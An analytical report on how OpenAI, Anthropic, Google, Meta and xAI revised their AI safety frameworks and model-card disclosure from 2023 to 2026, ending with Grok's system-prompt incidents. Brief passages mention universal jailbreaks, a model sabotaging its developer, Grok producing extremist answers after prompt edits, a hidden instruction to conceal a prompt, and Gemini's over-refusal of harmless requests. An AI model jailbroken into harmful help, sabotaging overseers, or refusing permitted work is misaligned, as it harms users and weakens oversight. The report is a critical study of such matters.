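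Critics answered that rules about use come too late for the most serious cases. A ban on campaign use might restrain a consultant who writes leaflets with ChatGPT, but it would do little about a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. The 2023 version defined critical persuasion in roughly those terms. The critics also pointed out that to know when an ability has become dangerous, a company needs to start measuring it before then.

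Anthropic noted in its 2025 policy that highly persuasive models might be a risk, but left them out because it did not think anyone understood persuasion well enough. Five months after OpenAI's decision, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for "harmful manipulation". The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google DeepMind said it had based the threshold on its own research into how models manipulate people.

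Google would probably not have started testing for persuasion if the evidence had clearly shown that developers could not do it. OpenAI therefore loosened its rules by choice. But there is no sign that one of its models was about to score high, so it does not seem to have loosened them to get a particular model released.

### What a company may do if a rival is careless

The other disputed edit in OpenAI's second version allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

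Fortune quoted critics of the changes, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Each company could use another's lapse to justify its own. If a rival released a model that helps amateurs with cyberattacks and has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could lower its protections considerably and still be more protective than that rival. A third company could then cite OpenAI's example to justify lowering its own protections.

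Safeguards have drawbacks, such as refusing legitimate requests from biologists or security researchers, and they prevent less harm once an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Both points support the clause, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met three of the four conditions, and outsiders can check only whether it made a public announcement.

Anthropic had a similar clause but attracted less criticism for it. A footnote in version 2.2 of its policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Neither of the changelogs for the 2025 versions lists this footnote as new, so it probably dates from October 2024, before OpenAI's clause. Anthropic's clause was looser in some ways, because the company could act before the rival had released anything and did not promise to stay more careful than the rival.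 Anthropic did promise to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to regulate.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the wording of the second version committed OpenAI to little, because it did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. The post also criticized OpenAI for not yet having worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Both criticisms are fair, and the first applies to most of OpenAI's competitors too.

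OpenAI did add Safeguards Reports, which outsiders could check. These would describe a model's protections and how well they worked, and would accompany OpenAI's reports on what the model can do. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to publish both with each new model.

### A security standard narrowed eight days before a launch

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reduced the requirements of its ASL-3 security standard. It did this by changing a footnote about insiders, meaning employees who might steal a model's weights.

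In version 2.1, in force since 31 March, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders, such as a skilled employee secretly working for a foreign government. In version 2.2, it excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

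Version 2.1 required Anthropic's security to guard against an engineer who maintains the servers that run Claude and decides to sell a copy of its weights to criminals. Version 2.2 did not, because the engineer's job comes with access to the relevant systems. Security still had to guard against a sales employee without such access, but that employee would have found the weights much harder to steal.

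Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The ASL-3 standard mainly addresses the danger that many amateurs could get a model's help with weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's restrictions on almost any subject, than through theft of the model's weights. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so employees added little to the risk. For the automated research threshold, the danger was that the model itself might sabotage the company, which had little to do with stolen weights.

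Thefts by engineers are probably less common than jailbreaks, but nobody can recall stolen weights the way Anthropic can fix a jailbreak after someone finds it. Meta could not recall LLaMA's weights after they leaked. The point about numbers is also hard to assess because, as critics noted, Anthropic had not published how many employees could request access or explained which systems counted as processing weights.

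Critics mainly accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security standard so that it could meet it. The company had recorded the change in its changelog, as its own policy required, and called the revision minor, but did not say there whether its security would have met the older standard. If it would not have, version 2.1 would have required Anthropic to take interim measures that gave the same assurance or, if that was impossible, to delete the weights. Given those consequences, a change eight days before the launch looks bad. Even if the reasons were sincere, it is the clearest case at any of the five companies of loosening a specific requirement just before it applied.

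A related dispute concerned ASL-4, the next level up. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, but in October 2024 it was still working on the thresholds that would require ASL-4. In version 2.1, Anthropic set two thresholds, one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. It also dropped the general promise to define each level's tests before reaching the previous level, because it had found that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups.

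When Opus 4 appeared, critics said that Anthropic had broken the 2023 promise. A defender replied that the company had clearly specified the thresholds and tested the model against them. The defender was right about the thresholds, but Anthropic had not described the ASL-4 safeguards in any detail. For the weapons threshold, it wrote only that it planned to add more information later.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

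On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called it the most significant update so far. Until then, Anthropic had promised to stop if it could not make a dangerous model safe, regardless of what its competitors did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry. Most of the strongest safeguards are in the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

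Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a post published the same day.

First, the tests had not given clear answers. Anthropic had expected to be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. But its models now passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. Passing these tests was not enough to show that the risk was high, either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but an ambiguous result could not do that.

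Anthropic also blamed politics. It said that governments had moved slowly, and that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

The third reason was that no company could meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible". If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

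This last argument is the best of the three, but it was as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, because competitors existed then too. By 2026, however, the thresholds were closer. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Reaching that threshold would not itself have required a pause. Anthropic was more direct about the timing in its post on version 3.0, where it said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and so before the promise became binding.

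Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but that "officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later". Other critics were angrier because they remembered Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding on the company. People who joined Anthropic or defended it in public partly because of that promise have a reasonable complaint.

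Anthropic offered more openness in return. It would publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining why it thought the benefits of its models justified the dangers. It would also publish a list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and grade its own progress. An outside expert would have to review the risk report if the models were capable enough and Anthropic had removed important information from the public version. The company has kept to the basic schedule so far, publishing a first report with the new policy and another in August (Anthropic, 2026). In April it said it had met two of its goals, one of which was to start several ambitious security projects.

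### The same test result under two versions

Versions 2.2 and 3.0 are easy to compare because they share a threshold, the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements after training a factor of 3, for a combined increase of about 35-fold a year. Two years of progress in one year would therefore mean a 35 times 35 increase, which Anthropic rounded to a thousandfold.

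Suppose Anthropic finds that its new model has probably reached this point. The company can protect the weights against criminals but not against a hostile government. One competitor is two months behind and has weaker safeguards.

| | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How Anthropic classifies the model | It has reached the higher threshold for automated AI research | It is "highly capable" |
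| Security against theft | At least ASL-4, strong enough to stop governments | Ambitious research projects on security; protection against governments is a recommendation |
| May Anthropic use or release the model? | No, until the ASL-4 security is in place | Yes, if its leaders judge that the benefits justify the risks |
| How the competitor matters | Anthropic could amend the policy to lower the requirement | Neither of the two rules that would force a delay applies |
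| Who must agree to go ahead | The board, in consultation with the trust, to amend the policy | The chief executive and scaling officer, plus the board and trust if the case relies heavily on the competitor's risks |
| What the public learns | The amendment, with an admission of the overall risk | A report comparing Anthropic's risks with its competitors' and explaining its decision |

The two rules in the fourth row are in an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all its serious competitors can make such an argument and it can't. In the example, Anthropic may continue because it has no clear lead and its competitor is careless. If the competitor were two years behind, version 3.0 would require a delay as well.

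Version 2.2 plainly did not allow Anthropic to deploy or even store such a model without the right safeguards, so the company would have had to change its policy to go ahead. Its detailed instructions on stopping were written for ASL-3, and how they applied here might have been disputed. Under version 3.0, stopping would be the company's choice. The delay rules may rarely apply, since the most likely situation is a race between several developers at similar levels.

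Anthropic later softened this slightly. In version 3.1, in April 2026, it made explicit that it could pause whenever it thought best. By version 3.4, in July, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the two cases. This is a statement of intention, so nobody could show that the company had broken it.

The July version also narrowed the shared threshold. Anthropic would not count it as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much, leaving overall progress at a normal pace. The company argued that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that such a balance would not be a sign of it. The definition is coherent, but it now allows a model to do a very large share of the company's research without triggering the rule.

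Version 3.0 is also in tension with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic explained the change publicly and at length, which meets the Seoul text's requirement for companies that change their approach. But it had also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its own threshold. In the example above, it might develop or deploy such a model anyway and cite its competitor as the reason.

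### Meta's framework and xAI's missed deadline

In its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reaches the critical risk level if it can't reduce the risk, according to AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*. Only a small number of experts would then have access to the model, Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* reported. For a model at the next level down, high risk, Meta would limit access inside the company and hold back the release until it had reduced the risk to moderate.

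Meta's senior managers make that judgement after considering the views of internal and external researchers. DevX reported that Meta did not think the science of testing was good enough to produce definitive numbers. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion a year later, after much more experience with thresholds, which makes Meta's position look less like an excuse for vagueness.

Meta replaced the document on 8 April 2026 with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) and said it covered a broader range of risks. At the same time, it published a safety and preparedness report for its Muse Spark model. The report is the more useful change because it lets outsiders compare what Meta promised with what it tested.

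xAI came closest to missing the Seoul deadline altogether. On 10 February 2025, as the French summit opened, it published a draft. xAI (2025) wrote that it expected the draft to apply to "future models not currently in development", and that it planned to release an updated version within three months. The company had technically published a framework on time, but one that covered none of the models it was then selling or building.

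xAI's three-month deadline passed on 10 May without a new version of the draft. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, credited the Midas Project with noticing the lapse. A second copy of the draft is dated 20 February, which would move the deadline to 20 May, but xAI missed that date too.

xAI's finished framework, dated 20 August 2025, covers "AI models such as Grok", which removes the draft's oddest limitation. But xAI described the framework's thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", so a reader can't tell which are binding.

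Critics objected most to xAI's honesty threshold. xAI would release a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* added that MASK has almost nothing to do with the danger xAI was using it to assess, that of a model escaping human control. xAI had planned to add more thresholds but, according to the post, did not reply to the criticism.

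xAI finished its safety framework in the summer of 2025, more than three months late. Criticism may have hurried it, but there is no direct evidence of why it finished when it did. The next version is probably better explained by a Californian law requiring such documents, since xAI replaced the framework on 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect. A June 2026 version borrows terms from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as xAI (2026) acknowledged in a note.

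### Changes that answered critics

The best examples of edits that answered a specific criticism are small and concern how Anthropic treats its staff. After the dispute over severance terms in mid-2024, the company promised in its scaling policy not to use nondisparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns. Anyone offered an agreement with such a clause may also disclose that the clause exists. The promise was in force by May 2025, and Anthropic kept it in the 2026 rewrite and in version 3.4.

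Critics had also asked where an employee could take a complaint about the people who run the policy. In version 2.2, Anthropic still sent reports to the responsible scaling officer but promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. In version 3.0, it gave staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. This is close enough to what the critics requested that they probably had some influence on the change.

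Some later changes gave more power to people outside management. In April 2026, Anthropic allowed its independent trust to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. It did not attribute this change to critics. In July, it slightly narrowed staff access to the reports, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Previously, all staff with normal clearance could read the complete reports. Now Anthropic must show them in full to at least 200 employees and can give the rest a lightly edited version.

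Anthropic was less forthcoming when it removed the White House commitments from its website, a change that came to light in March 2025. In version 2.2 of its scaling policy, published two months later, Anthropic wrote that the policy "helps satisfy our Voluntary White House Commitments", which supports Jack Clark's assurance that the company still intended to honour them.

Clark addressed whether the promises still stood but did not explain why the page had changed. Anthropic may not have wanted to advertise an agreement with the previous administration, or someone may have been tidying the site. Version 3.0 no longer mentions the White House or Seoul commitments.

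## Models released without safety reports, 2025

Outsiders need a company's test results to judge whether it follows its safety framework, and companies normally publish those results in a model card. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI each released a leading product before publishing its model card, and OpenAI released another model without one. The best documented case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose late model card led 60 British lawmakers to accuse Google of breaking a promise.

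### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental and said the model beat rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published nothing about safety testing. Within days it had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", TIME reported.

Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the model had no card because it was an "experimental" release. She said that Google had already run safety tests, that it released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, and that it would publish a card at the production launch. But Google had opened this trial to every free user, and her explanation would be a fair reason to skip a full report only if the trial were small. TechCrunch also found no card for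 Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though that model was already generally available rather than experimental.

Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. Fortune reported that the card was six pages long, and TIME reported eight. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported that the model broke Google's content rules slightly less often than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. It listed the main safety limitations as refusing too many harmless requests and sounding "preachy". Google included tests under its Frontier Safety Framework in its list of pre-release work, but gave no results from them and did not mention outside testers. It promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

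Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that he thought the missing results suggested Google had not finished its safety tests before the release, and perhaps still hadn't. He said Google might instead have finished the tests but now be withholding results until a model reached all its users. A Google spokesperson said any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

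On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included the dangerous-capability results. Google's framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and lower alert thresholds as early warnings. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level but reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. In one set of hacking challenges it solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google said it would test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

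Google partly answered Bankston in the expanded card. In a version updated on 9 May, it wrote that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google sets each alert threshold low enough that, if one model stays below it, no model built before the next round of tests should reach the critical level. By that reasoning, Google could release a new model before fully testing it for dangerous capabilities. It's unclear whether Google did so here, since the first card listed framework tests among those done before release. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to cross the cyber alert threshold, so if Google had relied on the previous model's results, it would have missed the warning.

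The cards required readers to take a lot on trust. For example, Google gave different scores for the same March model in April and May. In April, it reported that the model gave rule-breaking answers less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 3.6 percentage points for text prompts and 4.2 points for image prompts. In May, it reported differences of 7.0 and 0.8 points. Google explained that it had improved its automated tests and that the scores were not comparable with those in earlier cards.

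Google wrote that its own staff did not run open-ended tests of what the model knew about chemical weapons, but that its outside testers covered chemistry. It reported only the internal results for this whole category of weapons, so the model card left out the only open-ended chemistry tests that Google mentioned.

In June, Google published a longer technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and two older models. The company still had not named its outside testers or said whether they included any government.

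### The lawmakers' letter

PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, had its volunteers email their representatives about the release. On 29 August it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, with 60 signatories (later 63) from the British parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on children's rights online.

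In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and made three requests:

1. Google should define "deployment" so that it covers any model the public can use.
2. It should publish a specific timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models.
3. For each model, it should say which government agencies and independent groups took part in testing, and exactly when.

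A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments. The spokesperson said the company's models underwent rigorous checks during development, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The company also named three of the outside testers for the first time: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

Google then told TIME that it had given UK AISI access only after the release on 25 March. The spokesperson's statement that UK AISI had tested the model was therefore accurate, but a reader would naturally have assumed that the testing happened before the release. Google could argue that the model was still in development, because it did not call it finished until June. UK AISI could still find flaws for Google to fix in the final version, but it was too late to advise against letting hundreds of millions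 of people use the model.

The signatories singled out Google partly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, gave TIME this reason and said that other companies' apparent violations also worried the group.

### Whether Google broke its promises

Google could not plausibly claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too weak for the White House commitments to cover. As Transformer, a publication about AI, pointed out in April, Google had described the model as "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks". But the commitment to publish a report has no deadline, so Google's late report still met its wording. Nolan and Kahn noted that Google had also agreed to follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries issued in October 2023, which calls for public reports on the capabilities and limitations of advanced systems. That code has no deadline either,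 so the late report met its wording too.

There is a case for letting companies publish safety reports a few weeks after release. A same-day rule might lead them to rush the tests, or to take safety staff off more urgent work to finish the report. Google would have been in a much stronger position if it had announced such a schedule beforehand, but on 2 April it told Fortune only that a report was "forthcoming".

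The Seoul clause on assessing risks before deployment is hard to use against Google. The company said it had done internal tests before release, and nobody has shown otherwise. The clause also did not require outside testers at that stage. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background document for the letter, claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of this clause.

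They had a better argument about the clause that requires companies to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Fortune had asked Google whether British or American government testers had evaluated the model, and Google did not answer. It gave TIME the answer 157 days after the release. Google was probably in breach until late August, because the clause specifically names governments and Google had not said whether they took part. Its best defence is that the clause asks for a general account of its process, and that the April card did mention outside testers.

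### Other missing and thin reports

| Model or tool | Public release | Safety report | Gap in days | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | Early February 2025 | Late February | 22 | None for the delay; OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first card | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | 22 | The release was "experimental" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, dangerous-capability results | 25 March 2025 | 28 April | 34 | Google would publish such reports separately |
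| Meta's Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | A brief card at release | 0 | None for its brevity |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No card | – | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August, by the date on the card | 42 | None |

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI was as late with the feature's system card as Google was with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but drew much less criticism. At first only subscribers to ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan could use deep research, and OpenAI published the card when it opened the feature to cheaper plans. This resembles Google's reasoning about experimental releases, though OpenAI's early users, unlike Google's, were a limited group.

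Meta published its model card for Llama 4 on time, but Kahn and Nolan found it about as short and general as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lack of detail arguably mattered more for Llama 4, because its weights were free to download and Meta could not recall them.

Grok 4 had the longest gap between release and safety report. In July Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly criticised xAI for releasing the model without any safety documentation. Both worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but their own companies mostly avoided this practice. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. It had not published the results, so outsiders could not check them. TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4, but xAI's model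 card is dated 20 August. Either TIME missed the card or xAI published it after that date.

On 14 May, a month after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI responded to complaints about disclosure by launching a Safety Evaluations Hub. This web page listed scores for its models, including GPT-4.1, on refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks, avoiding factual errors and following the right instructions when instructions conflict. It gave the public some of the information that a system card would have contained, but it did not cover biological weapons or cyberattacks, the abilities for which OpenAI's framework sets thresholds. OpenAI described GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, in which it had found some risk, though not enough to prevent release. Without scores in those areas, readers could not tell from the hub whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold that GPT-4o had not.

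### How a label can exempt a model

These disputes often depended on what a company called a release. According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. A model that never leaves that stage may therefore never get a report. This seems to have happened with Gemini 2.0 Pro, which has no entry in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of its model cards. According to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only".

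On 16 April, Google began offering Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview and published the first model card for it. PauseAI described the preview as essentially the same model as the experimental version from March. The card supports this, because Google had run the benchmark tests in it on the experimental version. In the May card, Google went back to calling that version "Experimental" to distinguish it from a newer preview. By Google's account, then, the public was owed a card once the model was labelled a preview, but not while it was labelled experimental, although neither the model nor its risks had changed.

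The lawmakers wanted to avoid this by tying the duty to "deployment", and wrote that a system anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". This is a sensible threshold because a hundred invited testers can agree to report problems and keep the model to themselves, but the general public will include some people who want to misuse it.

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model is easier to defend. The company argued that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which it released with a safety report in the same week, did better on many benchmarks. Google's May card for Gemini happens to include scores for both o3 and GPT-4.1:

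| Test | o3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 83.3% | 66.3% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| Very hard questions across many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam) | 20.3% | 5.4% |

On these figures, GPT-4.1 was clearly behind the frontier, so neither the White House nor the Seoul definition would obviously have covered it. OpenAI could also argue that the model added little danger, since someone planning a cyberattack would get more help from o3. That argument holds only if GPT-4.1's safeguards were at least as good as o3's, which a system card would have addressed. Because "frontier" is a relative term, a company with one very strong model could also release a series of slightly weaker ones without reports, even if each was more dangerous than the models it had reported on a year earlier.

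Bankston was similarly worried about Google's plan to publish a full safety report "once per model family". Developers often adapt a model for a particular job, such as coding or cybersecurity, and the adapted version can behave quite differently from the original. Google has since published separate cards for some variants, including one that operates a computer and several that control robots, which partly addresses his concern.

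### Flagship releases since August 2025

Google has published safety reports on time for its main releases since then. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, the day the model was released, so the company had begun doing this before the lawmakers wrote their letter. The letter therefore can't have encouraged the change, though the criticism in April may have.

The letter more plausibly influenced what Google disclosed about outside testing. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, its next flagship, on 18 November 2025 and published a model card the same day. In the launch announcement, Google said it had given UK AISI early access, and it named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the independent assessors. It had taken five months to disclose this information for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three groups in December, when it expanded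 its partnership with UK AISI.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described what outside testers found, but called them only "third party evaluator(s)" when reporting their results on weapons. The testers concluded that on chemical and biological weapons, the model might save time for people with technical training but gave others little help, and sometimes hindered them. They rated its potential for misuse on radiological and nuclear weapons "moderate", the second lowest of four grades. Google wrote that they had tested a similar earlier version of the model and that the final version was not materially more capable, which suggests that they did the testing before the release.

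Google's response to the lawmakers' three requests was uneven. It largely met the request for names but did not give the exact dates of testing. It now runs its full set of early-warning tests for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model, a phrase that would naturally include a public experimental release. It does not seem to have published a timeline for future reports, so the public can only estimate when they will appear from Google's recent practice.

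European law may also explain some of this. In the Gemini 3 report, Google assessed its "systemic risk" processes. The term comes from the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

A safety report published promptly can still be hard to interpret. Google had earlier found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at first could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that did better on one of the biology tests, did not reach the alert threshold, but Google had changed its method between the two assessments. Under the older definition, a model reached the critical level if it could significantly assist someone with few resources, greatly increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. The newer definition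 also covers people with moderate resources, but requires additional expected harm "at severe scale" in specific scenarios. Google said the new method was better matched to real-world harm. That may be right, but a reader who compared only the threshold results would wrongly conclude that the newer model was less capable.

Google continued to report on safety at launch in 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and Kavukcuoglu announced its general release on 13 October. Google's list gives the same date for the model's card. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published that day, explained Google's approach to safety and security for the model.

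Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google had mentioned none of this testing in the first Gemini 2.5 card. Because Google reported promptly on both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, outsiders can confirm that its practice changed and that the change has lasted.

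TIME noted that OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-5 on the day it released the model in August 2025. Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and named UK AISI and Apollo Research among the outside testers. Both companies had usually published such reports with their main models, so OpenAI's launches of deep research and GPT-4.1 without them stood out.

xAI changed more, having started from almost nothing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from 7 April, covers malicious use and loss of control. It also includes assessments of the model's abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which xAI carried out under its safety framework.

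Meta's report on Muse Spark, from the same month, was a large improvement on the Llama 4 card. Meta released the model's weights in October 2026 before publishing the full report, much as Google had done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta's model card gave the public far more detail on the first day than Google had given in March 2025.

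## Grok's outbursts and the publication of system prompts, 2025

xAI released Grok 4, the model whose safety report came six weeks late, on 9 July 2025. The day before, the version of Grok that answers users on X had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It was the third time that year that xAI had blamed a change in Grok's instructions for answers that caused an outcry. From May the company also published many of those instructions, so outsiders could check parts of its explanations.

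### What determines a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's system prompt is only part of the text the model reads, but it accompanies every question, so one badly chosen line can distort answers on any subject. In 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot drew Vikings and Nazi soldiers as black and brown people. *Make The Prompt Public*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, attributes this to a hidden instruction to specify different genders and ethnicities in any picture of people. The instruction also told the model not to reveal it.

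Training shapes a model more deeply than the system prompt does, but takes much longer to change. Developers show the model many examples of good and bad answers, often graded by paid workers, until it tends to produce the good kind. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* cites internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, in which xAI advised such workers to mark examples of "woke ideology". In *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide*, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it is hard to make a model adopt one person's ideology quickly, but that a company could try to force it through the system prompt.

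Grok also searches X and the web, and the results become part of its input, so a hostile or joking post can influence an answer. Finally, the software that assembles the input can add instructions that are not in the prompt file, which xAI said happened in July.

Anthropic had begun publishing its prompts before xAI's scandals. On 26 August 2024 it posted the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps and promised to log later changes. In *Anthropic Release Notes*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) picked out instructions to respond as if "completely face blind" and to avoid opening with words like "Certainly". The prompts did not apply to the API, which other developers use to build products on Claude.

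Alex Albert, who announced the change, gave no reason for it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior*. But in a message that Willison (2024) quoted the same day, Anthropic acknowledged that users wanted to know when it changed Claude and that some found its answers less helpful than usual. It said it had not changed the model. A public log makes such assurances easier to believe, so customers' complaints probably contributed to the decision, although they were about quality rather than safety. Anthropic had already been fairly open, since its researcher Amanda Askell had publicly explained Claude's prompt that March.

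### An instruction to protect Musk and Trump

In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI let Grok repeat its prompts to anyone who asked, but did not yet publish them as files.

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction was real. He said an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had added it without asking anyone. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," he wrote.

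Babuschkin was right that openness had worked, because users found the line and xAI removed it. But by his account, one fairly new employee could change what Grok told millions of people about the company's owner. That weakness in xAI's release procedure mattered more than where the employee used to work.

Removing the line did not fully restore the old answers. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), when tested in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The company may have retrained the model, or different search results may have changed its answers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for xAI to be more open about its other means of control.

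### "White genocide" and three promises

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about attacks on white farmers, in response to unrelated questions about topics such as a baseball player's salary and HBO's name changes. CNBC reproduced the answers using several accounts and found that they had changed by Thursday morning, CNBC Africa reported.

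xAI explained itself on Thursday evening. It said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the statement, in which xAI made three promises:

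- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where developers share code along with a record of every change. The public could then review and comment on "every prompt change".
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, since whoever made this change had got round the existing process.
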